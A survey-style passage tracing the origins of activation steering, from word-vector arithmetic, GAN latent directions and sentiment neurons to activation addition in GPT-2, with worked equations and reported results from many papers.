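# Origins of activation steering: from plug-and-play language models to activation addition

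## What activation steering is and how to tell its variants apart

Activation steering is a family of techniques for changing a trained neural network's output by altering the numbers it computes while it runs. The network's weights, which are set during training, stay the same. Most of the work concerns language models, and the most common version adds one vector to a model's internal state to make its text more cheerful, for example, or to make it keep returning to the subject of weddings.

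The idea behind activation steering is older than its name. In 2013 researchers were doing arithmetic on the vectors that represent words, and by 2016 others were adding a "smile" direction inside image generators. The Plug and Play Language Model of 2019 used a classifier to adjust a language model's internal state. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, got comparable control by using the difference between the model's internal states on two short prompts. Comparing these methods requires some knowledge of how a language model produces its next word.

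### One forward pass

A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output. In a transformer like GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, it begins by splitting the text into tokens (words or pieces of words). A lookup table turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. The largest version, GPT-2-XL, has 1.5 billion weights, and each of its embeddings has 1,600 entries.

The vectors then go through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2-XL. Each layer computes something from the vectors it receives and adds the result back on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream: at any depth, the vector at a given position equals the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added there. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, one layer amounts to two additions, as Ferrando, Sarti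 and colleagues (2024) set out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*:

x_mid = x + Attention(x)

x_out = x_mid + FeedForward(x_mid)

Attention moves information between positions. At every position, the layer multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the current position's query with the key at each position so far gives a score. A softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, which gives weights that sum to one. The output is the weighted sum of the values, multiplied by one more matrix. Keys and values for earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so software usually stores them for reuse. Some interventions change these stored keys and values.

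The feed-forward block processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are called neurons.

After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

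The residual stream, keys, values and neurons are all activations, which the network computes anew for each input. Elhage and colleagues point out that, because layers add their outputs to the residual stream, whatever a layer writes there stays unless a later layer removes it. Most steering methods exploit this. A vector inserted by hand before layer 6 reaches all the later layers just as the earlier layers' outputs do.

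### Controlled generation and the four places to intervene

Training teaches a language model to predict the next token of ordinary text, but provides no direct control over topic or tone. Controlled generation is the problem of getting the model to produce text with a chosen topic, sentiment or style. The text must also stay fluent and relevant, because a method can make a model inoffensive simply by damaging its ability to write.

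The usual check for breakage is perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives each token, so a perplexity of 16 corresponds to guessing among 16 equally likely tokens. Some researchers measure how well the controlled model still predicts ordinary text, while others use a separate model to score the fluency of the controlled model's output. These two uses are easy to confuse.

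Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), who built IBM's open-source toolkit *AI Steerability 360*, sort control methods by where they act on a model p_θ(x). Here θ is the model's weights and x is the prompt.

Changing the weights produces a different model, p_θ′(x). In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on comments with low toxicity scores, and the share of toxic texts among a thousand generations fell from 4.8% to 1.8%.

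Changing the prompt, p_θ(σ(x)), needs no training. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues gave GPT-2 a document followed by questions, and it scored 55 F1 (a measure of overlap with reference answers) on the CoQA reading test. That matched or beat three of four baseline systems without using any of the more than 127,000 training examples. But prompting is unreliable in a model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions. In a comparison that Turner and colleagues report, prompting Meta's OPT model to reduce toxicity raised its toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.200 and the perplexity of its output from 8.9 to 54.3.

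Another approach leaves the model unchanged and alters its output probabilities, d(p_θ)(x). FUDGE, a 2021 method by Kevin Yang and Dan Klein, multiplies each candidate token's probability by a second model's estimate of how likely the finished text is to have the desired property.

The remaining place to intervene is the activations. Turner and colleagues, for instance, subtracted GPT-2-XL's activations on "Hate" from its activations on "Love" and added the difference while the model continued the prompt "I hate you because". The continuation became affectionate.

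Unlike prompting, which needs only a text box, steering needs software that exposes a model's intermediate values and lets the user overwrite them. Turner and colleagues note that commercial interfaces generally do not offer this, so steering is mostly available to people who can run a model themselves.

### The definition

Activation steering covers any method that controls a frozen model, one whose weights nobody changes, by altering its activations as it runs. Nearly all such methods come down to one operation:

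h → h + c·v

Here h is an activation vector, usually the residual stream at some layer and position. The steering vector v has the same number of entries as h, and the coefficient c sets the strength. A positive c pushes towards the property that v represents, and a negative c pushes away from it. The injection layer is the layer where the steering vector is added.

Raising c can make the model worse at its task. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied c on two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and separately measured the model's lean towards the target concept and its ability to give a coherent answer to the task. The log-odds of the concept rose roughly in a straight line for small coefficients and then flattened. The ability to answer coherently was highest near c = 0 and declined in both directions. Xu and colleagues suggest that a large shift moves h outside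 the region where activations normally lie, so the later layers receive inputs unlike any in training. This is a hypothesis, though curves derived from it fit the measurements well.

### Four questions that separate the variants

*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 settings that a user of the method has to choose, but four questions are enough to tell the main methods apart.

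The least computationally demanding way to find v is to run the model on text with the property and on text without it, and take the difference in activations, averaged if there are many examples. Another way starts from a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a property from a model's activations. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) trained probes of the form sigmoid(θ·x) to tell true answers from false ones, where x is the output of one attention head (one of the parallel units within an attention block). The best probe was right 83.3% of the time on held-out examples, against 50% for guessing. A probe's weight vector θ is a direction in activation space, and some methods, including the one in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), take v from it. The most computationally demanding way is gradient descent, which adjusts the entries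 of v step by step until the output scores well.

Whether a steering vector is averaged from activation differences or fitted by gradient descent can matter a great deal. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) used image generators that others had improved with reinforcement learning, and measured how much of the gain fixed vectors could reproduce in the original, frozen model. On a test of rendering legible text, the average activation difference between the improved model and the original recovered 21.5% of the gain. Vectors in the same places, fitted by gradient descent to match the improved model's output, recovered 94.4%. On a measure of human preference the gap was narrower, 61.0% against 90.8%. The figures do not carry over directly to language, because these are image models and the difference is between two models instead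 of two prompts, but they show that an averaged difference can miss most of what a constant vector can do.

Variants differ in the layers, component and token positions where they apply the vector. Most methods act on the residual stream, according to Deshpande and colleagues, but some act on attention outputs. Some use one layer and others use all of them. Token positions also vary. Activation addition (ActAdd) is the 2023 prompt-pair method of Turner and colleagues. In the Miehling toolkit, it adds its vectors only during the first forward pass, over the prompt. Contrastive activation addition, a later related method, adds one vector at every position the model generates after the prompt.

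The third question is whether v stays fixed or changes with the input. *FineSteer* (2026) distinguishes a global steering vector, which is an average computed once and reused, from a query-specific vector, which is a function of the activations on the current prompt. The Plug and Play Language Model goes furthest, computing a new change for each token it generates.

The last question is how much data the method needs. Activation addition can work from a single pair of prompts. Li and colleagues report that as few as 40 samples were enough to locate truthful directions, and Deshpande and colleagues used 128 pairs for each concept. Other methods use thousands. The amount matters historically because people can experiment casually with a method that needs only two words, which they can't do when it needs a labelled dataset. The sections below answer all four questions for each method.

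### A hard case: the bias term

The definition relies on a clean separation between activations and weights, and it is easy to construct a case where there is none. Many layers end with a linear step, Wz + b, in which the matrix W and the bias b are both weights. The bias is a constant that the layer adds whatever the input. Suppose the layer adds this result to the residual stream x, and someone then adds c·v at every position. The total is

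x + Wz + b + c·v = x + Wz + (b + c·v)

This is what the unsteered network would compute if its bias were b + c·v. Because of this equivalence, Li and colleagues could write the constant that their method adds at each layer into the model's bias terms, and they released the result as a stand-alone edited version of Llama 2. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) go further and describe steering vectors as layer-wise biases.

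The equivalence holds only if the vector is the same for every input and every position. Turner and colleagues call their vectors "virtual bias terms", but activation addition applies them at only a few positions near the start of the prompt, which an ordinary bias cannot do. Ferrando and colleagues also note that recent models such as Llama leave out bias terms, so the edit may have to create one. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) includes a short proof that, during training, a bias inside a layer and before a non-linear function receives a different gradient from a vector added to the residual stream. If the bias is in the final linear step, as in the equation above, the gradients differ only by a constant factor.

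By contrast, changing the matrix W by ΔW makes the layer compute Wz + ΔW·z. The extra term depends on z, so the shift varies across tokens and prompts. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that takes relatively little compute, adds the product of two thin matrices to W. Meral and colleagues point out that at rank 1, its smallest form, this product shifts activations along one fixed direction by an amount that depends on the input, which makes it a steering vector with a variable coefficient.

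To measure how much accuracy is lost by using constant vectors, Sinii and colleagues used reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems to train either all of a model's weights or just one constant vector added at each layer. On the GSM8K test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 87.22% with both methods. The base version of the same model started at 1.08% and reached 70.36% with the vectors and 76.49% with full training.

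Classifying methods by what they leave unchanged seems more useful than classifying them by which file stores the result. A constant shift to the activations that changes no weight matrix, and that a user can scale or remove, is activation steering even if someone has saved it as a bias term.

### A near neighbour: task arithmetic

Task arithmetic looks very like steering on paper. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tune a model on a task and subtract the original weights from the new ones. The difference, τ = θ_ft − θ_pre, is a task vector. They then edit the model by adding a multiple of it:

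θ_new = θ + λτ

With λ = 1 this gives the fine-tuned model, and a negative λ subtracts the change that fine-tuning made. To make GPT-2 Large less toxic, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned it on highly toxic comments, after which 57% of its generations were toxic, and then subtracted the change in weights from the original model. The toxic share dropped from 4.8% to 0.8%, and perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtraction worked better than the low-toxicity training described earlier, and a random vector of the same size had no effect. Training the model to make the toxic comments less likely reduced the toxic share to zero but raised perplexity above ten billion.

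Adding a task vector resembles h + c·v only in its algebra. A task vector has one entry for every weight in the model, hundreds of millions in this case, and making one takes a full fine-tuning run. The same vector is added to the weights whatever the input, but most of it changes matrices, so its effect on activations differs from input to input, as Meral and colleagues observe. The terms are nonetheless used loosely. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) lists the work of Ilharco and colleagues among sources of steering vectors, though it specifies that these are vectors "in weight space". Turner and colleagues distinguish the two, classing fine-tuning differences with methods that act on weights and prompt-pair differences with methods that act on activations.

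## Attribute vectors in word embeddings and image generators

An attribute vector is the average representation of examples that have a property minus the average representation of examples that lack it:

v = mean(z with the property) − mean(z without it)

Here z is the vector a model uses to represent a word, an image or a sentence. To give a new example the property, a researcher adds c·v to its z, as in the steering formula. In most of the early work, though, z was an entry in a lookup table or the input to a generator, not an activation partway through a network.

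### Word analogies

Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, trained very simple networks on news text, one of them to predict the words that appear near a given word. They kept only the vector that the network learned for each word. Earlier work had found that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lies closest to "queen", and Mikolov and colleagues built a test of 19,544 questions to measure how often such arithmetic works. To find the word that relates to "small" as "biggest" relates to "big", they computed

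x = biggest − big + small

and chose the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to x, meaning that it pointed in the most similar direction. Their best vectors gave exactly the expected word 65.6% of the time. Paris − France + Italy gave Rome, but the offset that leads from Microsoft to its chief executive, Ballmer, led from Google to Yahoo.

Each offset comes from a single pair of words, so it includes their other differences as well as the intended attribute. Averaging the offsets of ten pairs raised accuracy by about ten percentage points. Most later methods also average to reduce the effect of these other differences.

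Mikolov and colleagues made the test easier by excluding the three question words from the search. When Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, put them back, the closest word to x was the starting word ("small" in the example) in 93% of cases. Linzen also found that returning the starting word's nearest neighbour, without using the offset, was right for 70% of plurals, since "bananas" lies near "banana" anyway. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) attributes the problem to the offsets, which vary too much between word pairs to support the arithmetic. Word vectors do contain some shared directions, but the famous examples make them look more consistent than they are.

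The arithmetic also ends in a vocabulary search, and no network runs on the new vector. The analogies are therefore evidence about how representations are arranged, but they don't control what a model produces.

### Faces in a generative adversarial network

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator produces an image from a list of random numbers, called the latent vector, while the discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from real photographs. After training, the generator is a fixed function, so getting a different image requires changing the latent vector.

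Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained a GAN, DCGAN, on about 350,000 faces and applied the arithmetic used on word embeddings to its latent vectors. They took three generated men with glasses, three men without and three women without, and averaged the latent vectors in each group. They then subtracted the average for men without glasses from the average for men with glasses and added the average for women without glasses. From the resulting vector, the generator produced a woman with glasses. With one face per group the results were unstable, and the same arithmetic on raw pixels produced a noisy overlay of faces.

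That experiment computed its result entirely from averages. In another, Radford and colleagues applied a direction to faces that had not been used to compute it. They averaged four samples of faces looking left and of faces looking right, took the difference as a "turn" vector, and added varying amounts of it to random latent vectors, which made the generated faces turn. The evidence for both experiments is a set of pictures, without a success rate.

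In the same paper, Radford and colleagues also changed activations directly. They drew 52 boxes by hand around windows in 150 generated bedroom images, then trained a probe to predict from the activations in one of the generator's last layers whether a given spot showed a window. They removed the 200 channels that had positive weights in the probe, across the whole image. The generator mostly stopped drawing windows and put objects such as doors and mirrors in their place, though image quality dropped somewhat. Since the generator's weights stayed fixed, the experiment meets the definition of activation steering, although it deleted activations instead of adding a vector.

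### Averages over a labelled dataset

A plain GAN has no direct way to map a photograph to a latent vector, so the arithmetic applies only to faces that the GAN generated. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that compresses an image into a latent vector and a decoder that reconstructs the image. Its training also pushes the latent vectors towards a standard normal distribution. *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric* (Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues, 2015) combined the two designs in a model called VAE/GAN, which uses the VAE's decoder as the GAN's generator.

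They trained it on CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels for features such as eyeglasses, but withheld the labels during training. They then encoded all the photographs and computed an attribute vector for each label by subtracting the mean latent vector of the images without the feature from the mean of the images with it. They added this vector to a face's latent vector and decoded the result. When they added a fringe, the new hair matched the original face in colour and texture.

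Other vectors changed more than the intended attribute. The moustache vector also made faces more masculine, because the people with moustaches in CelebA are men. Larsen and colleagues warned that the method would have problems with any strongly correlated features, such as heavy makeup and lipstick.

### The smile vector and correlated labels

In *Sampling Generative Networks*, White (2016) computed a smile vector by subtracting the mean latent vector of non-smiling faces from that of smiling faces. White used it in an online service that automatically added smiles to photographs and removed them, and noticed that removing a smile also gave the face male features.

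A small calculation shows why. Suppose that a face's latent vector is a common average μ, plus a smile direction a if the person is smiling, plus a gender direction b if the person is a woman, plus other variation that averages out. Suppose also that 65% of the smiling faces and 45% of the others are women. Then

mean(smiling) = μ + a + 0.65b

mean(others) = μ + 0.45b

v = a + 0.20b

Adding v produces a smile but also moves the face a fifth of the way from the average man to the average woman. Subtracting v moves it the same distance in the other direction. At a coefficient of 3, the unwanted shift grows to three fifths of the way. More photographs from the same source would not reduce the shift, because the proportions of men and women would stay the same.

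The real imbalance in CelebA is somewhat smaller. White's counts imply that about 65% of smiling faces and 52% of the others lack the "male" label, so the smile vector contains roughly 0.13b. White's remedy was to repeat images from the under-represented groups until the dataset was balanced across both labels. If women then make up half of the smiling faces and half of the others, the calculation becomes

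v = (μ + a + 0.5b) − (μ + 0.5b) = a

and the gender direction cancels. After balancing, White could remove smiles without adding male features.

Some correlations reflect how faces work rather than who appears in the photographs. About 75% of the smiling faces in CelebA have an open mouth, compared with 23% of the other faces, so by the same calculation the plain smile vector contains 0.52 of the open-mouth direction. White balanced those two labels and got separate controls for smiling and for opening the mouth. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) similarly balances the smiling and male labels before computing vectors for other facial features.

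Balancing only works for properties that someone has labelled. VAEs tend to produce blurry images, and White tried to sharpen them by subtracting a vector computed from CelebA's "blurry" label. The images became sharper but also brighter, apparently because labellers were more likely to call a dark image blurry. CelebA has no brightness label to balance against, so White instead ran a blur filter over a large set of training images, encoded the originals and the blurred copies, and subtracted the means. Because each original differed from its copy only in blur, the resulting vector sharpened faces without brightening them. Prompt pairs in later language-model work should likewise differ as little as possible apart from the target property.

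White also used attribute vectors to detect attributes in images. The dot product of a face's latent vector with the smile vector gives a smile score, and a threshold on that score classifies the face as smiling or not. With a VAE, this method averaged 86% accuracy across the 40 CelebA labels, compared with 87% for the best purpose-built classifier in the comparison. These averages overstate how well every method works, because some labels are rare and always answering "no" does well on those. For smiling, which is close to an even split, the VAE's vector was 87% accurate, but a GAN's was only 68% accurate.

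### Differences of activations in an image classifier

Upchurch, Gardner and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Feature Interpolation for Image Content Changes*, did without a generator. They used VGG-19, a network that others had trained to classify photographs into object categories, and represented each image by its activations at three layers, joined into one long vector φ(x). To add a moustache to a face, they proceeded as follows:

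1. Find the 100 most similar faces with a moustache and the 100 most similar without one.
2. Average the activations in each group and subtract, which gives the attribute vector w.
3. Add a multiple of w to the activations of the original photograph, giving φ(x) + αw.
4. Search by gradient descent for an image z whose activations φ(z) are close to that target.

Step 4 is necessary because a classifier outputs a category, not an image. The search took 20 seconds for an image of 200 by 200 pixels. Upchurch and colleagues compared Deep Feature Interpolation with the VAE/GAN from Larsen's group, testing six changes, including glasses, smiles and older faces, on 38 photographs of men. The 136 crowd workers who judged the pairs preferred Deep Feature Interpolation by 12 to 1. The margin was widest for glasses, at 38 to 1, and narrowest for ageing, at 4.6 to 1.

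Choosing similar faces in step 1 addresses the problem that White solved by balancing. If the faces with moustaches were also older, w would include ageing, so Upchurch and colleagues matched both groups to the photograph on the other labelled features. In a related experiment that filled in missing parts of faces, the method drew two noses when it used too many neighbours, because it averaged faces pointing left with faces pointing right. None of the averaged faces had two noses.

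Of the early methods, Deep Feature Interpolation obtains its vector in the way most similar to activation addition, by subtracting activations inside a frozen network. This similarity bears on the later dispute over novelty. However, activation addition runs the remaining layers on the altered activations, whereas Deep Feature Interpolation discards those layers and searches for an input that would have produced the altered activations.

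### Finding directions inside trained GANs

By 2019, GANs could produce convincing high-resolution photographs, and several groups looked for better ways than subtracting averages to find directions in the GANs' latent spaces.

*Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (Shen, Gu and colleagues, 2019) introduced InterFaceGAN, which uses classifiers to find a direction for a property such as age. It generates 500,000 faces with a fixed GAN and scores each one for the property with a separate image classifier. It then fits a linear classifier to the latent vectors of the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces to find the flat boundary that best separates, for example, old from young. The direction is the unit vector n perpendicular to that boundary, and changing a face's latent vector z to z + αn changes that property in the image. For all five properties,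 the boundaries correctly classified at least 95% of held-out faces from the two extremes. Accuracy was 75% to 90% on the whole set, which includes ambiguous faces.

Correlated properties caused trouble here as well. The age and gender directions had a cosine similarity of 0.49, and making a face older tended to make it male. Shen and colleagues corrected this after the fact by subtracting from the age direction its projection onto the gender direction:

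n_age − (n_age · n_gender) n_gender

Subtracting from the age direction its projection onto the gender direction leaves a vector perpendicular to the gender direction. Moving along this vector doesn't change the gender score, so faces could age without changing sex. This method doesn't require rebalancing the data, but it can fail. In StyleGAN, a GAN that first converts its random input into an intermediate vector, moving along the age direction also added glasses, even though that direction was almost perpendicular to the glasses direction. The projection was close to zero, so subtracting it changed almost nothing.

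Optimisation needs no labels, provided that ordinary software can perform the desired edit. Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, worked with simple edits such as zooming, shifting and changing colour. Let G be the generator and edit(G(z), α) the image after the software has, for example, zoomed in by an amount α. They looked for the single vector w that minimises the average difference between

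G(z + αw) and edit(G(z), α)

over many latent vectors and step sizes. Fixed vectors of this kind worked about as well as paths that could bend as they went. Jahanian and colleagues spoke of "steering" in latent space, borrowing the word from steerable filters, an image-processing technique from 1991. The colour direction turned red sports cars blue but could not recolour fire trucks. They suggest that the limit comes from the training photographs, in which sports cars have many colours and nearly all fire trucks are red. If so, a direction can move an output only along variation that the model has already learned for that kind of object.

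Both of these methods start from a property that the researcher has in mind, whereas *GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) finds directions first and names them afterwards. Härkönen and colleagues sampled many random inputs, computed the corresponding intermediate vectors in StyleGAN, and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which those vectors varied most. A person then moves along each direction and names whatever changes. In the models they tried, the first 20 or so directions covered large changes of shape and viewpoint, and later ones controlled appearance and detail. Some directions mixed several properties, such as head rotation and gender. Applying the rotation direction only at the first three layers of the generator gave a much purer rotation, so the choice of layer affected what a direction did, as it later would in language models. Some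 properties stayed mixed even when the layers were restricted. Making a car sportier also tended to put it on an open road, which Härkönen and colleagues think may reflect the settings of car advertisements.

### Why the idea did not transfer directly to language models

An image generator has one latent vector per image, drawn from a distribution its designers choose. The vector determines the whole picture, so changing the vector is an obvious way to edit the picture. Knowing the distribution also helps in judging how far the vector can be moved. For a 512-entry latent vector, Shen and colleagues calculate that a random sample has less than one chance in a million of lying more than 5 units from a given boundary. Edits beyond that distance tended to produce a different person. White noted that random vectors with 100 normally distributed entries nearly all have a length close to 10, but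 the midpoint between two of them has a length of about 7, which would almost never have occurred in training. White therefore interpolated along an arc instead of a straight line.

A language model such as GPT-2 has no counterpart to this vector. For a prompt of 20 tokens, the 48 layers of GPT-2-XL produce 20 × 48 = 960 residual-stream vectors, none of which represents the whole text. Their distribution is a by-product of training, not something the designers chose. The model has word embeddings, but changing one changes a word in the prompt, not the tone of the text that follows.

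These differences made the transfer less obvious but did not rule it out. Upchurch and colleagues had already obtained good results by subtracting activations whose distribution nobody had designed. Researchers did not yet know which of the 960 vectors to change, or by how much. Meanwhile, others tried to build language models with a latent vector.

### Sentence autoencoders

A sentence autoencoder has an encoder that compresses a sentence into one vector and a decoder that writes a sentence from that vector. *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (2015) describes a variational version, which, like the image VAE, spreads its latent vectors smoothly over a simple distribution. The paper notes that a standard recurrent language model has no way to move gradually from one sentence to another. An ordinary autoencoder does, but the intermediate sentences were ungrammatical and the change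 was abrupt. The variational model made smoother transitions, although it reproduced its input less faithfully as sentences grew longer. In *Optimus* (2020), a larger model of the same kind, one path between two sentences starts at "the little girl plays with the toys", passes through "the children are playing in the playground" and ends at "there are children watching a train".

Once sentences had latent vectors, researchers could reuse the arithmetic from images. *Adversarially Regularized Autoencoders* (2017) describes an experiment in which a parser sorted a million generated sentences by main verb, subject and modifier. To change "sleeping" to "walking" in a given sentence, the method subtracts the mean latent vector of the other sentences whose main verb is "sleeping" and adds the mean for those whose main verb is "walking". The decoder then generates a sentence from the result.

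*Educating Text Autoencoders* (2019) applied attribute vectors to tense and sentiment, and measured the effect on sentiment. One of its models was trained to recover sentences from corrupted copies, a method called denoising, which is meant to place similar sentences near each other. The table below shows the results as the sentiment vector v grew. Accuracy is the share of outputs that a separate classifier labeled with the target sentiment. BLEU measures how much of the original wording survives, and lower perplexity again means more fluent text.

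| Model and size of the change | Accuracy (%) | BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without denoising, v | 7.2 | 86.0 | 33.7 |
| Without denoising, 2v | 57.5 | 27.4 | 139.8 |
| With denoising, v | 36.2 | 40.9 | 40.0 |
| With denoising, 1.5v | 73.6 | 18.2 | 54.1 |
| With denoising, 2v | 91.8 | 7.3 | 61.8 |
| System trained on sentiment labels | 81.7 | 12.4 | 38.4 |

A larger change altered the sentiment more often but left less of the original sentence and made the text less fluent. At 2v, the denoising model beat the specially trained system on sentiment but kept hardly any of the original wording. The arrangement of the latent space also matters, since the same arithmetic at 2v gave very different fluency in the two autoencoders, with perplexities of 61.8 and 139.8.

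All of these methods depended on a model trained around a sentence vector. They could not control an existing language model with its weights frozen, and by 2019 the models people most wanted to control, such as GPT-2, had no sentence vector to edit.

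## Single neurons as controls for generated text

A language model without a sentence vector still computes thousands of numbers for every token, and some researchers tried to control its text by changing a few of them. In a transformer, these are mostly the neurons of the feed-forward blocks. A recurrent network, an older design, reads text one symbol at a time and updates a state vector at each step. Each entry of that vector is a neuron. Many papers use the word "unit" for both kinds of neuron, and also for single entries in the output of other layers.

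Setting a neuron means replacing the value the network computed with a chosen one. Clamping means holding the neuron at the same value at every step, whatever the input. Scaling means multiplying the computed value by a factor, and a factor of 0 switches the neuron off. All three are forms of activation steering.

### Setting a neuron adds a vector

Setting a neuron looks different from adding a steering vector, but in a feed-forward block the two are the same operation. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write the output of the block as a sum with one term for each neuron:

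FeedForward(x) = m_1·v_1 + m_2·v_2 + … + m_n·v_n

Here m_i is the activation of neuron i, and v_i is the row of the second matrix that multiplies it. Geva and colleagues call v_i a value vector. Suppose the network computes m_i = a and someone replaces it with b. The other terms stay the same, so the output changes by

b·v_i − a·v_i = (b − a)·v_i

The layer adds its output to the residual stream, so changing a neuron's activation from a to b shifts the stream by (b − a)·v_i, where v_i is the neuron's value vector. This is the steering formula h → h + c·v, with v = v_i and c = b − a. For example, changing the activation from 0.4 to 3 shifts the residual stream by 2.6 times the value vector.

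The direction v_i is already in the model's weights, so it doesn't have to be computed from examples. The coefficient varies from token to token because the neuron's activation a does. Clamping the activation at 3 adds a large shift where a was near 0 and a small one where a was already near 3. Scaling the activation by a factor λ adds (λ − 1)·a·v_i, which is zero where a is 0.

Setting several neurons in a layer shifts the residual stream by the sum of their individual shifts. The smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons per layer and a residual stream of 768 entries, so setting enough neurons can in general produce a shift in any direction. Neuron control is restrictive only because it sets few neurons at a time.

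### The sentiment neuron

The best-known early example comes from a recurrent network, where the changed value feeds into the next state, so the simple sum above doesn't apply. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network with 4,096 units to predict the next byte of Amazon product reviews, without any sentiment labels. The dataset had more than 82 million reviews, and training took about a month on four graphics processors.

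They then fitted a linear classifier to the network's final state to tell positive reviews from negative ones. They looked at which units the classifier relied on and found one that tracked sentiment by itself. A threshold on this unit classified 92.30% of a test set of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

To test whether the unit also affected the network's output, Radford and colleagues fixed it at +1 or −1 at every step while the network generated new reviews. The reviews generated at +1 praised hammocks and well-fitting trousers, while those generated at −1 complained about blank packages and broken goods. The evidence is a page of random samples, with no success rate reported. The control was also imperfect, since some of the negative reviews contained favourable sentences. Radford and colleagues suggest that this might reflect the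 training data, which had over five times as many five-star as one-star reviews. *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) describes using the same method to give machine-written reviews a chosen sentiment.

Radford and colleagues could not say why sentiment ended up in a single unit. They point out that sentiment probably helps a great deal in predicting the rest of a review, and that this type of network multiplies its state entry by entry, which may make it more likely to keep a concept in one entry. A transformer's layers read and write the residual stream through full matrices, so there is less reason to expect a single sentiment coordinate there.

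### Tense, number and gender in translation

Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, measured how often neuron control works. They trained recurrent models on United Nations documents to translate English into five languages, then tried to change the tense, number or gender of particular words in the translations. They were motivated partly by gender bias in Google Translate, which had translated gender-neutral Turkish sentences as "he is a doctor" and "she is a nurse".

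Their procedure had three steps:

1. For each neuron in the part of the model that reads the English sentence, fit a simple classifier that predicts the property of the translated word from that neuron's activation alone. Rank the neurons by how well this works.
2. For each word to be changed, set the best neuron, or the best few, to α = μ1 + β(μ1 − μ2). Here μ1 is the neuron's average activation on words with the original property, and μ2 is its average on words with the desired one.
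3. Generate the translation and check whether the matching word now has the desired property.

With β = −1 the formula gives μ2, and values below −1 overshoot it. The difference of averages is an attribute vector restricted to one entry.

| Change | Neurons set | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present tense | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past tense | 1 | 49% |
| Number | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

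Bau and colleagues got these rates, their best, in a model that translates into Spanish. Many of the failures on tense were partial. In a quarter of the attempts to turn past into present, the source word no longer matched any word with a tense. Translation quality fell slightly, by about 2 points of BLEU, which here measures overlap with a human translation. Larger changes produced nonsense, though with the right grammar. When they pushed "the interested parties" towards the singular, the Spanish went from a correct plural to a correct singular and then to "gran útil" ("great useful").

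Gender had motivated the work but was the hardest property to control, and setting more than five neurons did not help. Bau and colleagues conjectured that the network spreads number and gender over more neurons than it does tense. They did not test this directly, but later work on other models found a similar pattern.

### Expert units in GPT-2

*Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff, 2020) extended this work from a few grammatical properties in recurrent networks to 1,641 concepts in transformers. It represented each concept by 100 to 1,000 sentences that contain it and a similar range that do not. Most concepts were particular senses of a word, such as "chair" as a piece of furniture. For 297 of them, the negative sentences contained the same word with another meaning, such as "chair" as a professorship.

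Suau and colleagues examined 414,720 units in GPT-2 Large, including outputs of the attention blocks as well as feed-forward neurons. To rank units for a concept, they recorded each unit's highest response in every sentence and sorted the sentences by that number. They scored each unit by average precision, which is close to 1 if nearly all the sentences with the concept come first. To make GPT-2 write about the concept, they forced the top k units, called "expert units", to the values they typically have when the concept is present. Here k controls the strength of the effect, much as the coefficient does for a steering vector.

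Suau and colleagues prompted GPT-2 Large with "Once upon a time" and forced expert units for "bird". With 40 units, the text mentioned treasures and a horse but no birds. With 60, it mentioned an invasion of house sparrows, and with 80, ancestors who rode on "chicken-like air wings". With 200, or 0.048% of the model's units, it broke down into repetitions of the word "bird". The useful range in this example was therefore narrow.

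A year later, the same researchers compared the method with others in *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models* (Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff, 2021). They gave GPT-2 Medium 1,037 prompts that mention occupations, such as "The nurse said that", and raised k until the model continued with "she" or "her" as often as with "he" or "his". This took a median of 15 units when they induced the concept "woman" and about 4 when they induced "man". Prompts with a strong stereotype needed more units.

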